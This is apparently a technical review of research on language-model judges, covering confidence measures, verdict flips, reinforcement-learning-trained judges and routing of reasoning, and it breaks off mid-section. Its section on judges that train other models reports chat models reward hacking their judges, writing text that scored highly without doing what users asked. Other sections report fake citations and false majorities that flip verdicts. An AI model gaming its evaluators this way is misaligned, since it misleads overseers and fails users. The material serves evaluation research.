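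Training a model to solve problems can make it a worse judge in some respects. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models as judges of answers about images. The judges applied one criterion at a time, such as logic or conciseness, and two criteria often favoured different answers. The paper also tested three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and charts. All three had become better at reasoning, but they were worse at recognizing these conflicts when they judged answers to reasoning questions.

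Disagreement between people may also be a sign of a difficult case. For each criterion in *Multi-Crit*, Xiong and colleagues compared the best judge's accuracy with the level of agreement among human annotators. The correlation was 0.73 for proprietary models and 0.36 for open models, though the second figure could easily be due to chance with only nine criteria. It is also less clear that a changed verdict is a mistake when people disagree.

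### Measuring a judge's confidence

Difficulty describes a case, whereas confidence describes how strongly one judge favours its verdict on that case. If the judge answers with the label A or B, the most direct measure is the gap between the two probabilities:

*gap* = |*P*(A) − *P*(B)|

A judge that gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05 has a gap of 0.90. At 0.70 and 0.30, the gap is 0.40.

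Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the permitted labels:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits when the judge is certain to 1 bit when both labels are equally likely. It ranks cases by confidence in the same order as the gap between the two highest label probabilities, so there is no reason to prefer either measure. The two can disagree when the judge can also declare a tie. If the judge gives 0.5 each to A and B and 0 to a tie, the gap is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 0.4 to A and 0.3 each to B and a tie, the gap grows to 0.1, suggesting more confidence, but the entropy rises to 1.57 bits, suggesting less.

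Wu and colleagues combine the gap with a second measure, based on how much probability the judge gives to tokens other than A and B. A judge that puts noticeable probability on irrelevant words may not be ready to give a verdict. They count a verdict as unsure only if both measures fall below their averages for correct verdicts in the training data.

Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but an evaluator can instead run the judge several times and record how often it gives its most common verdict. Feng and colleagues did this with 800 pairs of answers, 20 times each, and concluded that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. But the judges in their main test gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 57% of hard pairs when the answers swapped places. A judge can therefore give the same verdict almost every time even when that verdict depends on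 the order of the answers.

Agreement across repeated runs can also hide differences in how reliable a judge's verdicts are. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested Jev and seven other decision models, which give only probabilities. One of them, Kev 4B, gave the same verdict every time on each of 439 questions but was right on only about 65% of them. Repeating the request would make all its verdicts look equally reliable, while its probabilities at least vary from case to case.

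Voting over repeated runs has a similar weakness. Xiong and colleagues found that with a majority vote, o4-mini judged 37.1% of open-ended cases correctly on every criterion, up from 32.8%. GPT-4o showed similar gains, but for other models the most common verdict was not consistently better than a single one.

A judge that is confident by any of these measures can still be wrong. Solar Decide, another decision model, gave its chosen answers an average probability of 90% but was right in 67% of cases. For a reasoning judge, confidence also has to be measured before the reasoning reaches its conclusion.

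### Confidence and flipped verdicts

Lukassen and colleagues examined which verdicts flip after an irrelevant change to the prompt. They swapped the answers, padded one, added a fake citation, rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, or claimed that most people preferred one answer. They compared each new verdict with the decision model's verdict on the original prompt.

Their analysis is a logistic mixed model, a regression that estimates the chance of a flip while allowing for the fact that some cases are more fragile than others. In simplified form:

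log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*m* + β₂*c* + other terms

Here *P* is the chance of a flip, *m* is the distance of the judge's original probability from 0.5, and *c* is 1 if the original verdict was correct and 0 if not. The other terms account for the type of change, the decision model, the source of the questions, the relative length of the answers and the individual case. The researchers fitted the equation to 100,668 verdicts on altered prompts.

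Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.48). If a verdict at a probability of 0.55 has a 30% chance of flipping, a similar verdict at 0.85 would have about a 4% chance. In the raw figures from most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

Confidence gave little protection in two tests, where adding an emotional tone or a fake citation to the better answer flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%. The relative length of the answers had no clear effect on the chance of a flip.

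Correct verdicts flipped more often than wrong ones, with an odds ratio of 1.54. If a wrong verdict had a 10% chance of flipping, a correct one given with the same confidence would have about a 15% chance. Lukassen and colleagues attribute this largely to the design of the tests rather than to correct verdicts being more fragile. For example, the false majority always supported the worse answer, so it could sway a judge that had chosen the better answer but gave a judge that had chosen the worse one no reason to switch. Most of the other changes also made the worse answer more attractive or the better one less so.

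Different judges' verdicts tended to flip on the same prompts. When a decision model's verdict flipped, the verdict of an ordinary language-model judge from 2026 flipped on the same prompt 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the decision model's verdict held. So whether a verdict flips depends partly on the prompt, and one judge's flips may help predict another's.

These results come from changing the prompt. The decision models wrote no reasoning, so the regression doesn't show which verdicts a judge would abandon while reasoning. Close calls would probably change more often then too, but there is no reason to expect the same odds ratio of 1.54, because reasoning doesn't systematically push a judge towards the worse answer as a false majority does.

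### Predicting harmful reversals

None of these studies includes a model that predicts harmful reversals specifically. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, whose RM-Bench counts can be used to compare confident and unsure verdicts. They do not split their 331 harmful reversals by confidence, but their accuracy figures imply that only about 20 to 35 began with a confident verdict, so the table's percentages for right verdicts are estimates.

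| Initial verdict | Right at first | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong at first | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2,718 | about 1% | 142 | 32% |
| Unsure | 3,669 | about 8% | 1,433 | 63% |

Low confidence predicted harm from reasoning. Reasoning turned correct verdicts into wrong ones about eight times as often when the judge was unsure as when it was confident. But it also corrected unsure wrong verdicts twice as often as confident wrong ones, and there were ten times as many unsure ones. Among unsure verdicts, reasoning corrected 906 wrong ones and made about 300 correct ones wrong. A judge that skipped reasoning whenever it was unsure would avoid most of the harm but lose about three corrections for every error it avoided.

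Among confident verdicts, reasoning corrected 46 wrong ones and made 20 to 35 correct ones wrong, so it made almost no difference to accuracy. The judge was already right in 95% of these cases. Chance probably accounts for some of the reversals in both groups. The figures come from one judge on one benchmark, and the paper's counts for the other two benchmarks are too inconsistent to repeat the calculation.

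These counts also show why a study of flips needs to separate corrections from new errors. When the judge was unsure, wrong verdicts changed far more often than right ones, the reverse of what Lukassen and colleagues found with altered prompts. A regression that predicted only whether a verdict would change would mark all the unsure cases as risky, even though reasoning improved accuracy on them overall.

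A direct test would involve fitting two models. The first, fitted only to verdicts that were initially right, would estimate the chance *d*(*x*) that reasoning makes a verdict wrong, given features *x* such as confidence, subject and the strength of the answering model. The second, fitted only to verdicts that were initially wrong, would estimate the chance *r*(*x*) that reasoning corrects them. If *a*(*x*) is the chance that the initial verdict is right, the break-even rule could then be used to identify the kinds of cases where reasoning should improve accuracy.

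Confidence mainly estimates *a*(*x*). It is harder to find features that raise *d*(*x*) without also raising *r*(*x*). Such features would identify cases where a judge should trust its first verdict even when it is unsure.

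## Judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason

Developers can also try to improve a judge's reasoning through training, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its final verdict is correct. This discourages harmful reversals, but a long or badly argued trace gets the same reward as a short and sound one if both end in the right verdict. Judges trained this way generally became more accurate, and in one study they outperformed judges trained on the same data to answer immediately. The main evidence against shortening a judge's reasoning also comes from training. Chat models exploited judges that reasoned briefly more easily than judges that reasoned at length, although the chat models that looked best had learned to mislead the evaluator as well.

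### One training step

Wu and colleagues trained their judge with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that several other teams have also used for judges. A training step works as follows:

1. The judge reads one case and writes several complete judgments of it, eight in this study. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A program compares the verdict at the end of each judgment with the correct label. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format.
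3. The program turns each reward *r* into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group: *A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens in judgments with a positive advantage become more likely and those in judgments with a negative advantage become less likely. Limits keep each adjustment small.

If five of the eight judgments have correct verdicts, two have wrong verdicts and one has no readable verdict, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

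| Judgment | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 5 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Wrong format | 1 | −1 | −2.12 |

The unreadable judgment gets by far the strongest correction. If all eight judgments receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the case.

### What the reward does not measure

When a judge has only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning often reaches the right one, and a reward based only on the verdict gives it the same credit as good reasoning. Suppose four traces all correctly choose answer A over answer B. The first finds B's arithmetic error in 200 tokens. The second finds the same error but repeats the check for 3,000 tokens. The third rejects B for a fault it doesn't have. The fourth switches between A and B six times and happens to stop at A. All four receive a reward of 1, and every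 token in them gets the same advantage, including the tokens that describe the nonexistent fault.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one example as a success. Its trained judge compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease and chose the one that matched the label. One reason it gave was that the other list included vision loss, which it called untypical. This criticism is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, but a reward based on the verdict would still reinforce it.

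The reward discourages harmful reversals, because a trace that abandons a correct verdict scores 0 while others in its group score 1. However, the judge from Wu and colleagues still made some harmful reversals after this training.

Length has no direct effect on the reward unless the trace reaches the token limit. Wu and colleagues capped the prompt and output together at 4,096 tokens during training. A trace cut off by this cap has no verdict, so it presumably scores −1. The version of GRPO printed in *RM-R1* also divides each trace's contribution by its length. This gives short correct traces the strongest reinforcement per token, but it also weakens the per-token penalty for long traces that end in a wrong verdict. A wrong verdict after 2,000 tokens lowers the probability of each token only half as much as one after 1,000 tokens.

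Subtracting a small penalty for each token is an obvious remedy, but GRPO makes the strength of that penalty hard to control. Suppose all eight verdicts are correct, four after 500 tokens and four after 1,500. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which produces advantages of +1 and −1 however small the penalty was. When some verdicts are right and others wrong, the same penalty hardly matters. The judge would therefore learn to be brief mainly from cases where its verdicts already agree. That would be useful if those cases are easy, but the judge might also become brief on harder ones.

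### Differences in reward and training data

The table compares four families of judges trained with GRPO. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two not yet mentioned.

| Judge | Starting models | Cases for reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 20,000 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
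| J1 | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | 64,000, after training on 8,700 example traces | 1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 | 2 if right, −1.5 if wrong, plus smaller terms |

Wu and colleagues also list a score of 84.0% on RM-Bench for a similar judge, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model by Guo and colleagues (2025). That is about the same as the best RM-R1 judge's 83.9%.

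J1's training pairs needed no human labels. For 17,000 real user requests, a model wrote the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the answer was plausible but addressed the wrong question. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result.

RM-R1's judges first learned from reasoning traces written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial traces, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on hard chat cases. For those cases, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdict and had it write a corrected trace. Some of the training examples therefore justify a verdict supplied in advance, which may not be the best way to teach a judge to reach one.

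JudgeLRM scores each answer from 1 to 10, and its reward depends on the scores as well as on which answer wins. It gets a bonus of 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as the gap between GPT-4's, which makes overstating a preference more rewarding than understating it. If GPT-4 gave the answers 7 and 5, for example, a judge that gives 8 and 5 gets a higher reward than one that gives 6 and 5, although both are off by one point.

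The rewards for J1 and RM-R1 differ but should have the same effect. Replacing 0 with −1 for a wrong verdict doubles both a reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantage, which is the ratio of the two, doesn't change. Whitehouse and colleagues made this change in J1, and its score rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench but fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, a test with only 205 pairs. If their version of GRPO normalises rewards in the usual way, most of the change in both scores is probably chance variation between training runs. Other differences of a few points between J1 variants could also be chance.

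One version of J1 earned a reward only if it chose correctly in both orders of the same two answers. On a large test of objectively correct and incorrect answers, this made the judge more stable but not much more accurate: the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in each order stayed within a percentage point.

### Trace length and accuracy during training

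The traces of most pairwise J1 judges converged on about 500 tokens, even though training didn't penalize length. J1 judges that scored one answer at a time settled at 300 to 400 tokens, probably because they had no comparison to write. So rewarding correct verdicts doesn't necessarily make a judge's reasoning grow without limit.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable output. The judge produced longer, more repetitive traces and scored lower on all six test sets, by between 0.3 and 5.9 points. This looks like overthinking, but the bonus changed the style of the traces as well as their length, and the two largest drops could be due to chance.

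Chen and colleagues found that JudgeLRM's reasoning traces grew longer during training, and more so in the larger judge. To test whether encouraging length would help, they added a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning over 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the maximum length. On pairs with human labels, the bonus lowered the 7B judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is apparently averaged here over wins, losses and ties, from 75.1 to 71.3. But the judge's agreement with the human labels stayed at 78.3%. The bonus changed the kinds of error the judge made but not their number, so this is not overthinking in the sense of lost accuracy. The 120-token threshold, about a paragraph, is also too short to tell us much about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

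When the 14B RM-R1 model started reinforcement learning without first learning from example traces, its output grew steadily longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. When the model learned from example traces first, its output became shorter and then longer again, while its reward rose smoothly. Output lengthened in the later stages of both runs, but the reward fell in only one, so length alone is a poor explanation for the drop.

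They also trained RM-R1 judges with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and tested each under its own limit. Accuracy rose as the limit increased, which shows that a judge learns better with more room to reason. The experiment doesn't show the effect of cutting short the reasoning of a judge already trained to write long traces.

The RM-R1 study has the most useful control for testing whether reasoning itself helps, because it includes judges trained to give only a verdict. The table shows the 32B model's accuracy in percent. RMB is a large set of cases about helpfulness and harmlessness.

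| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Example traces, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The judges in the middle and last rows saw the same example traces, so access to stronger models' reasoning cannot explain the difference between them. Reasoning helped most on RMB and RM-Bench, where the verdict-only judges made many errors, and hardly at all on RewardBench, where they were already right about 91% of the time. However, the training methods also differed, since the verdict-only judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judge learned from rewards.

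Reinforcement learning without example traces raised the 32B model's average on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 95.8% to 92.5%. Under the break-even rule, a loss is more likely in this category because the model had so few errors to correct. But the loss is only about 12 of 358 cases, and the untrained model may also have reasoned before giving its verdicts.

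### Learning to answer at once before learning to reason

Wu and colleagues first trained their judge to give A or B as its first token, then used GRPO to train it to reason. To find out whether the first stage mattered, they trained other judges by reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the judges' percentage accuracy when they reasoned.

| Judge | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
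|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Reinforcement learning alone | 89.8 | 85.0 | 55.1 |
| 4B | Both stages | 90.5 | 84.5 | 69.4 |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning alone | 87.6 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| 8B | Both stages | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

The 4B judge's 14-point deficit on JudgeBench may reflect unfinished answers rather than worse reasoning. Wu and colleagues report that this judge often failed to give a definite verdict there. If 69.4% of the verdicts it did give were correct, missing verdicts in about a fifth of cases would account for the whole deficit. The judge may have run out of tokens, because prompt and output had to fit into 8,192 tokens and JudgeBench prompts averaged 1,660, compared with 599 on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, the 4B judge did slightly better without the first stage.

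The 8B judge's results are better evidence that learning to answer at once helps later reasoning, since it gained more than 4 points on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first stage gives the judge an intuitive verdict for its reasoning to build on. The second stage, which taught the judge to reason, changed the accuracy of its instant verdicts by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark.

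### Two ways of scoring JudgeBench

Wu and colleagues list a JudgeBench score of 72.4% for their own 8B judge alongside J1's scores of 42.0% for its 8B judge and 60.0% for its 70B judge. These scores are not comparable, because J1's count a pair as correct only if the judge chooses correctly in both orders of the two responses. Wu and colleagues appear to count each order separately, since their detailed results cover 700 verdicts on 350 pairs.

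Whitehouse and colleagues also report the accuracy for each order, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Judge | One order | Other order | Average | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.4 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 32.3 |
| J1 8B | 63.1 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| J1 8B, rewarded for both orders | 52.3 | 64.6 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| J1 70B | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 60.0 |

By this average, the 70B J1 judge scores between the 4B and 8B judges from Wu and colleagues, and its gap to the 8B judge shrinks from 12 points to less than 2. The small J1 judge still scores far lower.

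The choice of score also changes how much the training seems to have achieved. J1's training raised the 8B model's both-order score by almost 10 points but its average accuracy by only about 2. Most of the gain in the both-order score came from the model giving the same verdict in both orders more often.

### Training to judge and training to solve

Training a reasoning model specifically as a judge has not always improved it. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competitive programming problems. Without running any code, the judge had to pick the correct program, repair of a faulty program, or test case from each pair. Each pair appeared in both orders, and random guessing would score 50%.

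Three of the judges with 14 billion parameters were trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That starting model averaged 64.7% over the three tasks. RM-R1-14B, which was trained further as a judge, averaged 63.1%. DeepCoder, trained further on writing code, averaged 66.0%, and AceReason-Nemotron, trained further on maths problems and then on code, averaged 73.9%. Training to solve problems therefore helped more than training to judge. At 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 scored 5 points below its starting model.

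Jiang and colleagues blame the training data, which they think contained too little code and too many general preferences. RM-R1's data supports this explanation. Only about a ninth of it was dedicated code pairs, which a model made by planting bugs in working programs. The errors in CodeJudgeBench are real mistakes by strong models, and these are often subtler than planted bugs.

The prompts may also have contributed. The general models were prompted to solve the problem before comparing the answers, while RM-R1 ran with its developers' own prompt. RM-R1 also did not do worse in every case. The 14B judge slightly beat its starting model at recognizing correct programs. In a harder test, a judge had to prefer a correct program over every incorrect one in a set of five. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 32B RM-R1 judge succeeded in 39.4% of cases and its starting model in 26.5%. On programs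 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the RM-R1 judge did worse than its starting model, at 51.0% against 57.7%.

In the J1 study, by contrast, training Llama models as judges helped more than training them on general reasoning. The versions that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 general reasoning traces scored 2 to 3 points lower on JudgeBench than the original models, while J1's training raised the scores by about 10 points for the 8B model and 11 for the 70B one. But these are both-order scores, which favour a judge trained for consistency. J1's training pairs also came from the kinds of request and maths problem found in general benchmarks, whereas CodeJudgeBench covers only code. Training a model as a judge probably helps most when the training cases resemble those it will later judge.

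### Judges that train other models

Supplying training rewards is a harder test for a judge than a benchmark. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes judges more reliable in this role. They treated the large reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They trained the reasoning judges first on its reasoning traces and then with GRPO. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b rated the results.

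In this study too, reinforcement learning partly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly. It did little for their reasoning and mainly cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Chat models trained with non-reasoning judges soon earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model exploits weaknesses in the judge without improving. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When chat models were trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

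Those high ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the chat models had learned to write text that judges rated highly even though it did not do what the user asked. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, gave this text high ratings too. With this strategy, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Rewriting the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not fix the problem.

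Liu and colleagues also varied how much the judges reasoned, by training 8B judges on traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote at low, medium or high effort. The table also includes several of their other judges. Agreement measures how closely a judge's scores match gpt-oss-120b's, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Judge | Reasoning | Agreement | Ratings of the chat models by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
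| 14B | None | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B | Low effort, 43 tokens on average | 79.9 | Most reward hacking of the three efforts |
| 8B | Medium effort, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 8B | High effort, 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B | High effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning without example traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as with no reasoning |

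This is direct evidence against assuming that shortening a judge's reasoning does no harm. Cutting the reasoning from 982 tokens to 200 lowered agreement with gpt-oss-120b by only 3 points, but the chat models trained with the shorter-reasoning judge did noticeably worse. Agreement also poorly predicted how useful a judge was for training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet chat models exploited it in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect.

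But "stronger" in this study means more highly rated by gpt-oss-120b, which the best-rated chat models had learned to fool. A small judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's long traces may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. If a chat model exploited those weaknesses, its ratings from both judges would keep rising even as its answers became useless. The results therefore show that more reasoning removed some weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, but they can't show that it produced better chat models.

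Length alone probably doesn't explain the high-effort judges' success. The judge in the last row of the table also reasoned before scoring, and its agreement was about the same as the 4B judge's, but it had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces. Chat models exploited it much as they exploited judges that didn't reason.

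## Choosing which cases a judge should reason about

Routing means deciding case by case whether the judge should reason. If the cases that reasoning harms can be picked out in advance, routing should improve accuracy as well as save computation, so it is also a test of overthinking. So far, routers have saved a lot of computation but prevented little harm. In the most detailed test, a rule based on the judge's confidence cut token use by 22.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged, but it avoided only 5% to 8% of the harmful reversals.

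A routed judge differs from one that always reasons only on the cases it skips. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (harmful reversals avoided − helpful reversals given up) / number of cases

A router can save tokens by skipping reasoning on some cases, even if reasoning would neither correct nor spoil any of them. To raise accuracy, it has to skip more cases that reasoning would spoil than cases that reasoning would correct.

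### A switch based on two confidence measures

Wu and colleagues built a switch into their judge, using their two measures of confidence in its instant verdict. One, *C*ᴵ, is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other is calculated from the *k* = 20 most likely tokens other than A and B, and falls as those tokens become more likely:

*C*ᵀ = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P*(*x*)

According to the paper, the 8B judge reasons only if *C*ᴵ is below 0.642 and *C*ᵀ is below 15.108. When both are, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which starts the reasoning. An instant verdict takes about 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one about 27 seconds.

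In an invented example, the judge gives A a probability of 0.74 and B 0.26, so *C*ᴵ is 0.48. The 20 next most likely tokens have a probability of one in a million each, so *C*ᵀ is 13.8. Both measures are below their thresholds, so the judge reasons and may change its verdict to B. If those tokens had a probability of one in ten million each, *C*ᵀ would be 16.1, and the judge would answer A without reasoning.

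The published savings don't fit this rule, however. A judge that reasons only when both measures are low should skip at least as many cases as one that uses either measure alone. But on all three benchmarks, the combined rule saved fewer tokens than either measure alone. On JudgeBench, it saved 6%, compared with 29% for the gap alone. The judge may instead have skipped reasoning only when both measures were high, in which case it would have reasoned in both versions of the example. Different thresholds for the single measures could also explain the discrepancy.

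### How much harm the switch removed

The table shows the 8B judge's accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Never reasoning | Always reasoning | Switching | Tokens saved by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

The largest gain from switching, 0.57 points on JudgeBench, is 4 of 700 verdicts. If skipping reasoning were as likely to make a verdict wrong as to make it right, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. When the 4B judge switched, it used 19.2% fewer tokens and became very slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks.

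The 8B judge's average rose only because it weights the three benchmarks equally. RM-Bench has more than eleven times as many verdicts as JudgeBench, and about 27 fewer of them were correct with switching. The next table breaks down the skipped cases. Wu and colleagues report how many helpful reversals the judge gave up, and the number of harmful reversals it avoided can be calculated from the change in accuracy.

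| Benchmark | Verdicts without reasoning | Harmful reversals avoided | Helpful reversals given up | Net change in right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,768 of 5,970 | about 23 | 18 | +5 |
| RM-Bench | 2,860 of 7,962 | about 19 | 46 | −27 |
| JudgeBench | 59 of 700 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Total | 5,687 of 14,632 | about 46 | 64 | −18 |

Reasoning on every case would have caused between about 590 and 860 harmful reversals, a wide range because the paper's counts conflict. The switch avoided about 46 of these but lost 64 helpful reversals. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the switch turned reasoning on for 95.8% of the cases that reasoning could correct. However, it also turned reasoning on for at least 92% of the cases where reasoning would change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

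The switch was still a much better way to save tokens than skipping the same share of cases at random, which would have lowered average accuracy by about 1.8 points. Reasoning made no difference in most of the high-confidence cases.

On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, reasoning lowered the 4B judge's accuracy by 5.6 points. The switch still let it reason on 91% of these questions, and the judge was no more accurate on them than when it always reasoned. A rule against reasoning on knowledge questions would have produced about 16 more correct verdicts, or 2.3 points on the whole benchmark. For the 8B judge, the same rule would have produced only about two more, and such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results.

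Skipping more cases didn't help overall. Using the gap alone, the 8B judge gained 7 verdicts on JudgeBench but lost about 82 on RM-Bench and 23 on RewardBench.

### Other signals for switching

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar switch on a judge with 14 billion parameters, but in this case skipping reasoning clearly lowered accuracy. The judge averaged 76.8% over the same three benchmarks when it never reasoned, 81.1% when it switched and 82.9% when it always reasoned. It skipped reasoning only if one letter was at least 148 times as likely as the other. Even among these very confident verdicts, reasoning would have corrected more errors than it introduced.

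The training may explain why reasoning was so useful there. The judge gives an initial verdict, reconsiders it and gives a final one. In training, Zhu and colleagues used each case twice, once with the initial verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B, and rewarded only the final verdict. The judge therefore practised correcting wrong initial verdicts, but this stage did not directly train it to give initial verdicts itself.

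*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among quick answers to decide which cases need reasoning. The model gives several quick answers with different sampling settings and reasons only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the benchmark cases skipped reasoning. A case would also skip reasoning if the model made the same mistake in every quick answer.

Another option is to send uncertain cases to a different model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) reports that sending a small reward model's uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1 worked better than sending randomly chosen ones. This result is useful in practice but is weak evidence about overthinking, because R1 is also a much stronger model.

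Confidence can also be a poor guide to which cases benefit from extra effort. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), choosing cases by the margin between the judge's scores captured only 5% of the gain from an ideal choice. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval and choosing the cases with the widest intervals captured 26%.

### RACER: learning to route within a budget

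A router can also learn from examples where reasoning helped or hurt. Zhang and colleagues ran judges with and without reasoning on the same training cases and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. They then trained a small neural network to choose the mode. The network's only input is a numerical summary of the question and the two answers, so the choice is made before the judge writes anything.

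In the basic version, the router π maximises expected accuracy within a cost limit:

maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*c*] ≤ *C*

Here *r* is 1 if the chosen mode gives the right verdict and 0 if not, *c* is the token use relative to the non-reasoning mode, and *C* is the budget. With a budget of 4, the judge may use, on average, up to four times as many tokens as it would without reasoning.

A router trained this way may overspend or choose badly once the cases change. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), which plans for the worst case among data distributions close to the training data:

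max over π of [ min over *q* in *U* of E_q[*r*] ] subject to [ max over *q* in *U* of E_q[*c*] ] ≤ *C*

Each distribution *q* gives new weights to the training cases. The set *U* contains those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution *p* is at most δ:

Σ *q*(*i*) log(*q*(*i*)/*p*(*i*)) ≤ δ

A larger δ lets the weights move further from their original values. Because *q* only reweights the training cases, RACER can guard against a change in the mix of those cases but not against new kinds of case.

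Searching through every possible *q* would be impractical, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst ones have a simple form. In practice, RACER approximates them by comparing each case with the average of its batch:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((*r̄* − *r*ᵢ)/τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)/τ)

The accuracy term gives more weight to wrong verdicts, and the cost term gives more weight to expensive cases. A smaller τ makes the reweighting stronger. Suppose 80% of the verdicts in a batch are right and τ is 1. Each wrong verdict then counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one, so wrong verdicts make up 40% of the total weight instead of 20%.

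Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of cases and let the router choose a mode for each.
2. Look up whether the chosen mode's verdict was right and what it cost.
3. Compute the two sets of weights.
4. Adjust the router to increase weighted accuracy − λ × weighted cost + β × entropy. The entropy term keeps the router from committing too early to one mode.
5. Update the price of computation: λ ← max(0, λ + η(weighted cost − *C* − βλ)), where η is the step size. The price rises when the router overspends and falls when it has money to spare.

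At the end, Zhang and colleagues keep the version of the router with the highest validation accuracy among those that stay within the budget. They also prove that the procedure converges on a single best router. The proof assumes that any mixture of two allowed routers is also allowed. This is not generally true of neural networks, so in practice the guarantee holds only up to an approximation error.

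### RACER's results on shifted data

Zhang and colleagues first tested the two kinds of reweighting separately, with Qwen3-4B as the judge and a budget of 2. They tested every router on OffsetBias, a set of answer pairs on which reasoning costs 4.7 times as much as not reasoning.

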